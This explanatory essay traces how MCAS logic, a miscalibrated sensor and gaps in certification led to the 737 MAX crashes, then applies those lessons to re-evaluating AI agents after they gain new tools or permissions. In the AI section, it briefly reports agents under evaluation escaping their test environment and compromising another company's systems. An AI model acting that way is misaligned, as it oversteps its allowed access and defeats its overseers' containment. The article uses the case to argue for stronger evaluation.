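# The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the certification of automated decision systems

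## MCAS and the two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle jet airliner and the fourth generation of the 737 family. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved its design on March 8, 2017. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after takeoff from Jakarta, Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX 8, crashed about six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. On each flight, a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash.

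The fullest account of the Lion Air crash is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee. For the second crash, it is the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by EAIB, Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations because Boeing designed and built the aircraft in the United States. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares the two accident flights with an earlier flight that had the same kind of fault but that a different Lion Air crew landed safely the night before the first crash.

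### Angle of attack, the stabilizer and trim

A wing makes lift by meeting the air at an angle, the angle of attack (AOA). A larger angle gives more lift until the airflow breaks away from the upper surface and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The remedy for an approaching stall is to lower the nose. AOA is different from pitch, the angle between the nose and the horizon. For example, an aircraft sinking fast with its nose level can have a high AOA.

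The 737 MAX has two AOA vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage. Each vane swivels to line up with the passing air, and two electrical resolvers inside it measure the rotation independently. One resolver serves the computer that runs the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The other serves an air data unit, which uses AOA in calculating the airspeed and altitude shown in the cockpit and also passes it to a flight control computer. A fault in one vane can therefore affect all of these systems. On both accident flights, it set off the stick shaker, made the captain's airspeed and altitude disagree with the first officer's, and fed a false value to MCAS.

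Two surfaces on the tail control pitch. The pilots move the elevators, at the rear edge, by pushing or pulling the control column. The horizontal stabilizer, a larger surface ahead of the elevators, pivots as a whole through about 17 degrees. Its setting is called stabilizer trim. In a well-trimmed aircraft, the nose stays where the pilot wants it without force on the column. If the stabilizer is set too far nose-down, the pilot has to keep pulling to hold the nose up, and with a large error the force needed is very heavy. The cockpit indicator shows trim in units, from 0 (full nose-down) to about 17. The Ethiopian crew took off with trim at 5.6 units and the Lion Air crew with trim at 6.6.

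One electric motor moves the stabilizer. Pilots run the motor with switches on their control wheels, and the autopilot and other automatic functions run it too. Two cutout switches are beside the thrust levers. Moving either one to CUTOUT cuts power to the motor, so neither the pilots' electric switches nor any automatic function can move the stabilizer. The pilots can then move it only by turning a pair of large wheels by hand.

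### Why the aircraft had MCAS

Boeing derived the 737 MAX from its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation, and gave it a new engine, the CFM LEAP-1B, with a larger fan and a redesigned nacelle (the housing around the engine). Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing also had to mount the bigger engines further forward and higher. This makes little difference at ordinary angles of attack, but at high angles the nacelles generate lift, and because they are ahead of the aircraft's center of gravity, that lift pushes the nose further up. According to the NTSB, Boeing found this effect through tests and analysis during preliminary design, at high angles of attack and middling Mach numbers (speed relative to the speed of sound).

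The concern was how the controls would feel. As a pilot pulls toward a stall, the column should need more and more force, which warns the pilot and makes it hard to go too far by accident. A nose-up push from the engines reduces that force. Boeing studied several remedies, then made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS as an extension of the speed trim system, which already moved the stabilizer automatically in manual flight. MCAS trimmed the nose down at high AOA, which made the pilot pull harder and reduced the tendency to pitch up. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds. Both versions were intended for an unusual maneuver that an airline crew might never fly.

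### The logic as delivered

The software on the accident aircraft worked in the following order, according to KNKT and NTSB:

1. MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully up. (Flaps are the panels that pilots extend from the wing for takeoff and landing, so the function stayed inactive until the crew retracted them during the climb.)
2. One of the two flight control computers ran MCAS on any given flight. The left computer took the role when the aircraft powered up, and the two then alternated flight by flight. Each computer received AOA from the vane on its own side.
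3. If that AOA value exceeded a threshold, which varied with Mach number, the computer commanded nose-down trim at a high rate. The size of the command depended on AOA and Mach number. The longest activations on the accident flights lasted nine or ten seconds.
4. Once AOA dropped below a reset threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back to its original position.
5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their electric trim switches. Doing so also reset the function, after a delay of five seconds.
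6. If the AOA value was still high at the end of those five seconds, MCAS commanded nose-down trim again.

When the vane works correctly, this sequence ends by itself because lowering the nose lowers the AOA. But if the vane read far too high whatever the aircraft did, MCAS could repeat the sequence any number of times, as long as the flaps stayed up and the pilots kept using their trim switches.

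According to KNKT, step 5 relied on the assumption that pilots who used the switches would trim all the way back to neutral. But a short burst of pilot trim reset MCAS just as a full correction did, and the next activation started from wherever the stabilizer then was. The first activation on the Ethiopian flight moved the stabilizer 2.5 units. Two movements of that size, with only a little pilot trim between them, would take it from a normal takeoff setting almost to the nose-down stop.

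Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, and on the MAX when MCAS is not active, pulling the column back triggers a switch under it that cuts off any nose-down command to the stabilizer. MCAS was designed to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing modified the switching module on the first officer's side to disable this cutoff while MCAS was active.

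### Lion Air's sensor

The Lion Air aircraft, registered PK-LQP, had been in service for less than three months when its instruments began to show faults. On October 9, 2018, its maintenance computer logged an out-of-range signal from the left AOA vane. From October 26, the captain's display intermittently lost its speed and altitude readings and showed warning flags in their place. Engineers in Manado and Denpasar ran self-tests, reset circuit breakers and erased the fault messages, but the flags came back. On October 28, an engineer in Denpasar decided to replace the left AOA sensor.

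The old sensor did have a fault, an intermittent break in the wiring of one resolver coil, which investigators found when they examined it that December. The coil worked above roughly 60°C and failed below that. This fit the flight data, which showed the readings dropping out during cruise on two of the flights, when the air temperature reached about −20°C. But the aircraft's computers could detect this kind of fault, and they marked the data as invalid and displayed flags instead of wrong numbers.

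The replacement sensor came from another airliner. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had fitted a new vane, calibrated the sensor and approved it for service in November 2017. It read about 21 degrees too high, which investigators attributed to miscalibration during the repair. The sensor had no electrical fault, so the aircraft accepted its false readings as valid.

A test at installation should have caught the error. The recommended method needs a special fixture, which Denpasar did not have. The permitted alternative is to move the vane by hand to its upper limit, center and lower limit and check the value on the stall warning computer at each position. The engineer did not record the values. He later gave investigators photographs as evidence of the work, but KNKT found that one was taken before the sensor arrived and that those of the test showed a different aircraft. The error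 went unnoticed, and Lion Air returned PK-LQP to service that evening.

### The flight that landed

The next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, was the first with the new sensor. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted for takeoff and continued for the entire flight. The left airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the right ones. When the flaps came fully up, the stabilizer trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed back, but the stabilizer trimmed nose-down several more times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself.

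The captain moved the cutout switches to CUTOUT. When he returned them to normal, the problem came back almost at once, so he switched the motor off again and left it off. The crew worked through three checklists, including the one for a runaway stabilizer, and flew on to Jakarta trimming by hand. The flight recorder shows one last automatic nose-down command at about 10,000 feet, but the stabilizer did not move.

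The crew told the engineers in Jakarta about the disagreement in airspeed and altitude and a warning light for the system that adjusts the feel of the elevators. They left out the most important facts, that the stick shaker had activated and that they had used the cutout switches. An alert for disagreement between the AOA vanes would have directed the engineers to the faulty sensor, but a software error had left the alert inactive on this aircraft. The engineers flushed the left air data lines, cleaned an electrical connector, obtained satisfactory test results and released the aircraft at 2:30 in the morning with the faulty sensor still in place.

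### Lion Air flight 610

Flight 610 took off at about 6:20 the same morning with a new crew. The two AOA values differed by about 21 degrees from the takeoff roll to the end of the recording. The captain was flying, and from the start his stick shaker was active and the instruments disagreed. Within about a minute, the first officer reported a flight control problem to air traffic control and asked for a place to hold.

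The flaps reached the fully up position at 6:22:33. The stabilizer immediately trimmed nose-down for ten seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain trimmed the nose up and called for the flaps to be extended again, and MCAS did not activate for the almost two minutes they were out. The flaps then retracted again, and the cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of the change.

MCAS activated again at 6:25:27, as soon as the flaps were up, and kept activating until the end of the flight. The NTSB counted more than 20 nose-down inputs in the last six minutes. Typically MCAS trimmed down for several seconds, the captain trimmed up for about as long, and then MCAS began again. For five minutes this kept the stabilizer between roughly 4.5 and 6.3 units, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile the first officer searched for and then read the checklist for unreliable airspeed,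 while controllers frequently interrupted with headings to steer. The crew never identified a runaway stabilizer and never used the cutout switches.

At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over the controls. MCAS then trimmed the nose down for eight seconds, which moved the stabilizer from 5.4 units to 3.4. The first officer responded with one second of nose-up trim, which recovered 0.1 units. His later inputs were longer but did not offset MCAS, and the stabilizer reached 2.9 units, then 1.3, then 0.3. He pulled harder on the column, increasing the force from 65 pounds to 93 (about 42 kilograms), and said twice that the aircraft was flying down. MCAS was active again when the recording stopped at 6:31:54, about a minute after he took control.

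For more than 20 cycles, a pilot kept the aircraft in the air by undoing nearly all of each MCAS movement, but once the corrections became shorter than the activations, the aircraft was lost within four cycles.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa at 8:38 local time on March 10, 2019. Its left and right AOA readings agreed during the takeoff roll. Shortly after liftoff, the left reading fell to 11.1 degrees, rose to 35.7 and then jumped to 74.5 within three quarters of a second. The right reading never exceeded 15.3 degrees, leaving a difference of about 59 degrees. The left stick shaker started, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings dropped below the first officer's.

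The captain tried twice to engage the autopilot before it engaged on the third attempt and stayed on for about half a minute. During that time the crew began retracting the flaps. The false AOA reading caused the autopilot to lower the nose to gain speed that the aircraft did not need, and the autopilot then disconnected. Four seconds later, at 8:40:00, the flaps were up and MCAS activated for nine seconds, bringing the trim to 2.1 units. The captain was pulling with about 90 pounds of force. He trimmed up for only two seconds, which recovered 0.2 units.

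Five seconds after the captain released the trim switch, MCAS activated again. This time he applied nose-up trim for nine seconds, which reversed the second MCAS movement but left most of the first. The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and they set them to cutout at about 8:40:38. EAIB found that a third MCAS command followed five seconds later but the stabilizer did not move, which shows that the switches had worked.

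They had also fixed the stabilizer at 2.3 units, more than three units below its takeoff setting. The pilots had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds for the next two and a half minutes to hold the nose up. The engines stayed near takeoff power throughout. The false AOA reading had made the left airspeed figure wrong, so the flight management computer stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle, without explicitly alerting the crew. The aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots at 8:41:21 and then reached between 360 and 375 knots.

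The hand wheel was the only remaining way to move the stabilizer. At 8:41:47 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer tried it manually and answered nine seconds later that it was not. Air loads on the tail grow with speed, and simulator trials have since shown that a pilot may be unable to turn the wheel when the aircraft is flying fast and badly out of trim.

Around 8:43:11 someone in the cockpit returned the cutout switches to normal. The recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric switches, too short to make much difference. Five seconds after the second one, MCAS activated for the last time and moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1. The nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to almost eight degrees below it within three and a half seconds. When the recording ended, 23 seconds after MCAS activated, the aircraft was more than 40 degrees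 nose-down at 500 knots.

Investigators still disagree about how much the pilots' actions contributed and about why the vane failed. EAIB points to a history of electrical and flight control faults that began 18 days after delivery: fluctuating altitude and vertical speed readings, uncommanded rolling under autopilot, and a shutdown of the auxiliary power unit three days before the crash. It argues that a bird strike can't explain any of these. US investigators concluded that an object, most likely a bird, hit the vane just after takeoff and broke it off. The earlier faults suggest electrical trouble, but none was in the AOA vane, which read normally until the aircraft was in the air. The sudden jump in its readings fits an impact well, though an electrical failure can also be sudden, and the Ethiopian chief investigator reported no sign of a strike. Both accounts describe the same MCAS sequence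 after the false readings began.

### What the certificates covered

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. To get one, the manufacturer must show by analysis, testing or both that the design complies with every applicable regulation. For large airliners in the United States, the main body of rules is Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, which includes requirements for control systems, automatic systems that improve stability, alerts to pilots and the effects of equipment failures. All of these requirements are relevant to MCAS. A manufacturer that develops a new version of an approved aircraft can apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one, and Boeing did this for the 737 MAX.

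The aviation authority of the country responsible for an aircraft's design issues its type certificate. For Boeing, that authority is the FAA. Authorities in other countries usually validate or accept the original certificate rather than repeat the whole certification process, as Indonesia and Ethiopia did for the 737 MAX. The FAA's judgment of the design therefore influenced the aircraft's approval in other countries as well.

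An airworthiness certificate, issued by the country that registers the aircraft, certifies that an individual aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. PK-LQP received its certificate on August 15, 2018, valid for one year and with no limitations. Its miscalibrated sensor was a defect in that one aircraft, the kind that airworthiness certificates and maintenance rules are meant to control. MCAS, however, was part of the approved design, and every 737 MAX carried the same logic, 387 of them by the time of the grounding. An inspector who compared any of them with that design would have found that MCAS conformed to it.

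## Deciding when a changed system needs a new assessment

The FAA approved the 737 MAX as the twelfth derivative of a design it first certified in 1967, so the agency and Boeing had to decide how much of the aircraft needed a new assessment and which edition of the rules each part had to meet. Similarly, when Boeing gave MCAS more authority in March 2016, a year before certification, it had to decide which safety analyses to redo.

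Two inquiries examined these decisions. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel the FAA convened after the second crash, with experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, draws on internal Boeing documents and criticizes both Boeing and the FAA more harshly.

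### The Changed Product Rule

The FAA amends its design regulations continually to improve safety, and a completely new aircraft has to meet the latest amendments. For changes to a design that the FAA has already approved, the Changed Product Rule determines which amendments apply. When Boeing applied, the rule worked as follows:

1. If a change was "substantial", meaning so extensive that the whole aircraft needed a substantially complete investigation, the manufacturer had to apply for a new type certificate.
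2. If a change was smaller than that but still "significant", the changed areas and any areas that the change affected had to meet the amendments in force on the date of application.
3. The manufacturer could ask for an exception for an area that the change did not affect. It could also ask for one where meeting the latest amendment would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety.
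4. An exception allowed the manufacturer to use an earlier amendment, but never one older than those the existing design had already met.

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX on June 30, 2012. According to the House Committee, Boeing's paper on the differences from the previous model listed 201 changes: 56 to the airframe, 94 to systems, 36 to propulsion and 15 to payload. MCAS appeared briefly, as one of several software changes to the flight control system. Three weeks later the FAA ruled that the 737 MAX was a significant change, so the latest rules applied wherever Boeing did not obtain an exception.

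JATR found that the FAA staff involved had no doubt that the aircraft qualified as a derivative. The guidance on what made a change substantial focused on large structural changes and did not count new software, or a new role for the pilots, as a reason to require a new certificate. The 737 MAX ended up with a mixture of rules dating from 1967 to 2012, plus some later ones that Boeing chose to meet. About 40 regulations had exceptions.

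One exception concerned how the cockpit alerts pilots to faults. Most airliners certified since the early 1980s have a central display that lists faults and helps the crew decide which to deal with first, but the 737 does not. In June 2012, Boeing staff warned in an internal presentation that the existing alerts would not meet the latest rule, and that complying would add considerable cost and schedule risk. They proposed asking for an exception on the ground that compliance was impractical, and asked finance staff to help structure "our cost story". The FAA eventually agreed. After the crashes, some experts told reporters that a central display might have reduced the pilots' confusion, since both crews faced several warnings at once.

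Another rule required Boeing to show that trained pilots could safely do their work with each piece of cockpit equipment, alone and in combination with the rest. The public record of the certificate listed this rule as applying to the entire aircraft, but JATR found that the FAA and Boeing had applied it only in part. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to the rule, and nobody designed a test of how pilots would cope with it.

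### The case for approving a derivative

Regulators have good reasons to let a manufacturer keep old parts under old rules. By 2012 the 737 had been in service for more than four decades, long enough to reveal faults that analysis of a new part might miss. Pilots and mechanics who know one version are less likely to make mistakes with a similar one, and a regulator with limited staff can concentrate on the changes.

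Modifying an existing aircraft is also much cheaper than developing a new one. In 2011 the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated that a new aircraft would cost Boeing about $10 billion to develop, against about $3 billion for putting new engines on the 737. Airbus had launched a re-engined version of its competing A320 in December 2010, and Boeing was about to lose much of a large order from American Airlines. If every improvement required a new certificate, manufacturers would have a reason to leave old designs as they were.

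When Boeing asked for exceptions, it relied heavily on the argument that differences between the 737 MAX and its predecessor could confuse pilots. This assumed that the pilots would have experience on the older model. JATR pointed out that some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and that the first officer of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had moved to the MAX without flying the older model first.

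Experts disagree about whether a new type certificate would have prevented the crashes. A special committee appointed by the US Secretary of Transportation asked a wide range of people about this in nearly all its interviews. It reported that the experts consistently said a new certificate would not have brought more rigorous scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the 737 MAX told the Senate in June 2020 that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing leave out modern safety features.

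The engineer is probably right about the cockpit alerts, since a new design would have been subject to the current rule. But the special committee's answer is more plausible for MCAS. Boeing changed the function during flight testing, which also happens with new designs, and a new certificate would not by itself have made Boeing revisit the safety analysis.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing had used an earlier version of MCAS on the KC-46A, an Air Force refueling tanker based on the 767. The House Committee reports that this version, unlike the one on the accident aircraft, could move the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. It also used at least two AOA sensors, and a pilot could deactivate it by pulling back on the control column. Even so, Boeing's engineers told JATR that they did not regard MCAS on the 737 MAX as new or novel, partly because it was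 already in use on the tanker.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to present MCAS as familiar. In mid-2013, employees discussed whether to stop using the name outside the company and describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. They wrote in their notes that if they emphasized it as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. Boeing told the House Committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators by name and had expressly called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had provided such information but concluded that the company had played MCAS down.

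The first version of MCAS on the 737 MAX was intended for high-speed windup turns, in which the pilot steadily tightens a turn and the load on the wings rises. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. A Boeing requirements document from July 2015 limited each movement of the stabilizer to 0.6 degrees.

Test pilots then found that the aircraft did not handle well near a stall at lower speeds, so Boeing decided to use MCAS there as well. Slower air exerts less force on the tail, so the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. On March 30, 2016, the 737 MAX program's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a redesign that raised the limit on stabilizer movement by MCAS to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. KNKT reported the same final figure, as quoted by the aviation site AirInsight.

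MCAS moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, according to JATR. At that rate, a movement of 0.6 degrees takes a little over two seconds. A movement of 2.5 degrees takes about nine seconds, which is close to the length of the longest activations on the accident flights.

The redesign also removed a safeguard. The original MCAS activated only at a high g-force, so a false angle-of-attack reading could not trigger it in ordinary flight. The new version had to work near a stall at 1g, the normal load in level flight, so it could not require a high g-force. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, a single false reading could now trigger it.

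### What Boeing updated, and who knew

Boeing rewrote the software requirements to match the new design. The documents that were supposed to show whether the design was safe did not keep up, as JATR found when it compared them:

| Document | Status after the redesign |
|---|---|
| MCAS software requirements | Updated. Revision C covered high speed only, Revision D added low speeds, and the certified aircraft had Revision E. |
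| System safety assessment | No update for MCAS beyond Revision C of the requirements |
| Preliminary system safety assessment | No description of the low-speed function |
| Certification plans | No description of the low-speed function |
| Analysis of single and multiple failures | No update to its AOA failure cases after the introduction of MCAS |

Boeing did not revise these documents for two reasons. It judged that high speed was the critical case for MCAS, so the existing assessment would also cover low speed. The failure analysis also already included a scenario in which one AOA signal was lost and the other was wrong. Boeing rated that combination as catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not worsen the rating. But that scenario did not cover the effects of a single sensor failing, which is more likely and is what happened on both accident flights.

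Investigators noted that, because of the hazard grade Boeing gave to an unintended activation, the company did not test the full 2.5-degree movement in a simulator or look at repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

Boeing had opportunities to update its safety analyses to reflect the redesign. It submitted further revisions of two analyses related to MCAS to the FAA in November 2016 and January 2017, many months after the redesign. But JATR saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software beyond Revision C.

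Some people at the FAA knew that MCAS had been expanded. Boeing told the House Committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed it in certification flight tests. In March 2016, Boeing planned for FAA pilots to try the redesign in a simulator that June and in the air in July.

Others at the FAA did not know about the redesign. About three hours after the meeting that approved it, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who was unaware of the change, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign. Engineers who relied on the certification documents would not have learned how MCAS was built, what signals it used or how far it could move the stabilizer. JATR concluded that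 the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through unconnected groups.

Teal told the committee's staff that a change to MCAS would have required an update to the certification plans. That update would have shown the new limit to the people responsible for judging the design. Observing MCAS in a test flight is a poor substitute, because a pilot who sees it work correctly learns little about how it will respond to a false sensor reading.

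### Following the rule and missing the hazard

JATR concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the Changed Product Rule. It found that the process worked well enough for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how systems worked together, or human factors, the study of how people use and respond to equipment.

The angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors are the clearest example. They were the same as on the previous 737, and none of the changes on the 737 MAX affected them, so a process that looked at changes and the areas they affected had no reason to examine them again. But their failures had become much more dangerous, even though the sensors were no less reliable, because the new flight-control software, MCAS, used their readings. A false reading could mislead the pilots, as it could on the older aircraft, and it could now also cause MCAS to move the horizontal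 stabilizer on the tail.

Boeing carried over its assumptions from earlier aircraft about how a crew would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading, without formally checking whether those assumptions still held once MCAS was added. It also presented each change to the FAA separately, showing that the change met the relevant regulation. Over 50 years and many versions, nobody had to ask whether the basic design had become too old to support modern safety features, and there were no criteria for deciding whether it had.

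Members of the panel, whose charter did not require consensus, made two main recommendations about this part of the process. The first was to revise the Changed Product Rule so that regulators evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its pilots and mechanics. Regulators would assume that a change affects everything until the manufacturer shows otherwise, and would examine the parts that affect the change as well as those it affects. The depth of the assessment would depend on how much the change mattered to the aircraft as a whole. The second recommendation was to set criteria for when an old design needs a new certificate, and to write guidance that takes software and the crew's role into account.

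The other recommendation, the panel's fourth, was that the FAA be involved early in certification and know about all design assumptions and all later changes. The panel also suggested feedback paths, so that a design change would lead people to reconsider safety and the effects on the crew. Under such a system, the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees would have reopened the safety assessment whether or not Boeing thought the high-speed case was worse.

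The FAA and Boeing used "issue papers" to record and settle difficult questions. They wrote 88 for the 737 MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. JATR believed that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required one, because the system used the stabilizer in a new way. Writing it would then probably have revealed the danger that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators, which happened on both accident flights.

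### When an AI model changes without retraining

The developer of an AI model has to make similar decisions. Some changes are obvious, such as training a new model or training an existing one further, but others leave the model untouched. For example, a company can connect a model to a web browser, a customer database or a payment system, turning a chatbot into an AI agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions in software or on the internet. It can also raise the agent's spending limit, remove a step at which a person approves its actions, or use it for medical questions when it was tested on office work.

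Giving a model new permissions doesn't change its scores on earlier tests, but those scores may no longer be enough to judge whether it is safe to use. Suppose a model misreads one invoice in a thousand. If it only writes summaries, a person may notice and correct the mistake, but if it can make payments, the same mistake could send money to the wrong account. Like the angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor on the 737 MAX, the model is as reliable as before, but a new function now depends on it.

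A rule that requires a new evaluation only after retraining or a large rise in test scores would miss such a change. A better rule would also require one after the system gets new tools, broader permissions or new uses. Evaluators would then need to review the model's known weaknesses and determine which ones the change had made more dangerous. They would also need to evaluate the whole system, including the software around the model and the people who are supposed to supervise it.

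The comparison with MCAS is limited because an AI agent's list of permissions may not show everything it can reach. The authority of MCAS was a number in a requirements document, and anyone who saw both versions of the document could tell that it had grown. In July 2026, according to an OpenAI report, agents under evaluation broke out of their test environment by combining several security flaws and compromised another company's systems. An assessor who had checked only what the agents were allowed to do would have underestimated what they could reach.

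Developers also change their products much more often than aircraft manufacturers do, and a full evaluation after every change would be impractical. The panel's idea of matching the depth of an assessment to the importance of the change is useful for this reason. Changing the wording of a menu should need very little assessment, while giving an agent the power to delete files or spend money should need a lot, even if the model has not changed since it passed its tests.

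### Does normalization of deviance explain it?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 737 MAX crashes and the way companies develop AI share a pattern. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had seen erosion in the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, without anyone having to be malicious or knowingly reckless. Then the seals failed during a launch in cold weather, destroying *Challenger* and killing its crew.

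The paper identifies four causes. Commercial or political pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success creates false confidence. Information about risks gets lost between parts of an organization. Independent overseers become too close to the people they oversee. Barkett and colleagues argue that all four are present in AI development, and that a company can complete every step of its safety process and still drift toward disaster.

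The MCAS record strongly supports that last point. JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. A draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in the information Boeing had provided but no rule violations. There is also good evidence of commercial pressure and of information getting lost.

The evidence for false confidence from past success is weaker. Boeing took comfort from the tanker and from decades of experience with the 737, but MCAS had no long record of harmless failures in airline service for people to get used to. The 737 MAX had been carrying passengers for only 17 months when the first one crashed, and the most important change to MCAS came in a single redesign. The closest parallel to the shuttle's seals is one warning from June 2016, when a test pilot reported that MCAS was working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. Engineers discussed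 repeated activations and false sensor readings, but they explained the warning away and decided that the possibility of a false reading did not require a redesign.

The 2013 discussion about the name also fits the theory of normalization of deviance badly. That process is supposed to happen without anyone deliberately trading safety rules against other goals, but these employees openly considered how to describe a function in a way that avoided more certification and training work. This looks more like a calculation about regulation than a gradual change in what people considered normal. The employees may still have sincerely believed that the function was safe, and the House Committee said it was difficult to know whether Boeing's later omissions were deliberate.

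Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct proof for AI. Safety researchers have left leading companies, and the companies have revised their safety policies, but the same might happen at organizations that were learning from experience. Barkett and colleagues also note that AI developers are much more aware of these risks than Boeing or NASA were. They recommend that each new generation of models have its own evidence of safety, independent of how well earlier ones performed.

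They also suggest testing their theory by comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies. If the companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information, and the thresholds for action should become stricter or more precise. If standards are drifting, the policies should become more permissive, and changes should tend to follow competitors' moves.

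## Checking the requirements as well as the code

Writers on the 737 MAX crashes often say that MCAS worked as designed. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) makes this claim and blames the design. *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* (Appicharla, 2023) quotes two software specialists, Daniels and Tudor, who wrote that the software "implemented its requirements correctly" and that the requirements caused the disaster. If they are right, more testing of the code would not have prevented the crashes.

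The phrase combines three questions:

1. Did the code do what its detailed specification required?
2. Did that specification meet Boeing's own higher-level requirements for MCAS?
3. Were the higher-level requirements enough to make the aircraft safe?

### Three levels of "as designed"

The MCAS code probably met its requirements. On both accident flights, MCAS followed the logic that KNKT and the NTSB describe, and the investigations did not blame a coding error.

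By contrast, the software for the alert that warns of disagreement between the AOA vanes did not do what Boeing wanted. Boeing intended the alert to work on every 737 MAX. *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021) explains that a supplier accidentally tied it to an optional display while fixing something else, and that Boeing's testing missed the mistake. A better test against the requirements would have shown it.

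Some experts think that software engineers share responsibility even if the MCAS code was correct. In *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, Bergstra and Burgess (2020) note that outsiders know little about the specification, and accept that the software may have followed it perfectly. But they argue that engineers have a duty to look for harmful interactions between features, a classic problem in software engineering. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, was more doubtful. When the software engineer Gregory Travis suggested in *IEEE Spectrum* that the people who wrote MCAS had played a part, Ladkin (2019) replied "I doubt it" on a system safety mailing list.

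The answer to the second question is no. The House Committee found two requirements in Boeing's internal documents that MCAS failed to meet on both accident flights:

- "MCAS shall not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane."
- "MCAS shall not interfere with dive recovery."

Both appear in a document dated March 30, 2016, the day Boeing approved the larger stabilizer movement. In October 2019 John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial airplanes division, conceded much of the point to the committee. He said that Boeing had assumed the crews would trim out the MCAS movements, and that when they did not, MCAS put the aircraft into a dive from which they could not recover.

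In June 2016, the test pilot reported that MCAS was undoing his trim inputs. That sounds like an objectionable interaction with piloting, but the engineers who reviewed the report recorded "no real requirement violation". One had written two days earlier that he did not think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up badly out of trim. Another asked what would happen if the AOA value was faulty, and a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. That may have been true of a fault the computers could detect, like the broken wiring in Lion Air's original sensor, but MCAS would not shut down immediately if a false reading looked valid.

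The conflict may have been missed partly because "objectionable" is hard to test. A programmer can implement a limit of 2.5 degrees and a tester can measure it, but whether an interaction is objectionable depends on the speed, what else has gone wrong and how many times MCAS has already activated. Someone at Boeing had to turn the word into specific test cases, including one with a false AOA reading.

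The third question is harder. The requirements were good, because an aircraft that met both under all conditions would probably have survived the false readings. But neither mentions sensor faults, so engineers could judge MCAS by how it behaved when the sensor was right. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2020) suggests another gap. If Boeing inherited the detailed requirements from an earlier MCAS, they may not have suited the new goal of making the MAX fly like the previous 737.

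Daniels and Tudor recommend formal methods, in which engineers write requirements in a mathematical language and use software to check them for completeness and consistency. Such a check could reveal a contradiction between the MCAS logic and the rule against objectionable interactions, but only if someone had first defined "objectionable" precisely and included false sensor readings in the analysis.

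### What DO-178C and ARP4754A check

Two industry standards guide this work in civil aviation. ARP4754A covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C covers software. Engineers use ARP4754A to decide how rigorously to apply DO-178C (MSDN Magazine, 2019).

| Standard | What developers check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | The software meets the requirements that system engineers assigned to it, and tests cover those requirements and the code. | The system requirements themselves |
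| ARP4754A | The system requirements are correct and complete, and the finished system meets them. | Assumptions that the engineers share and do not think to question |

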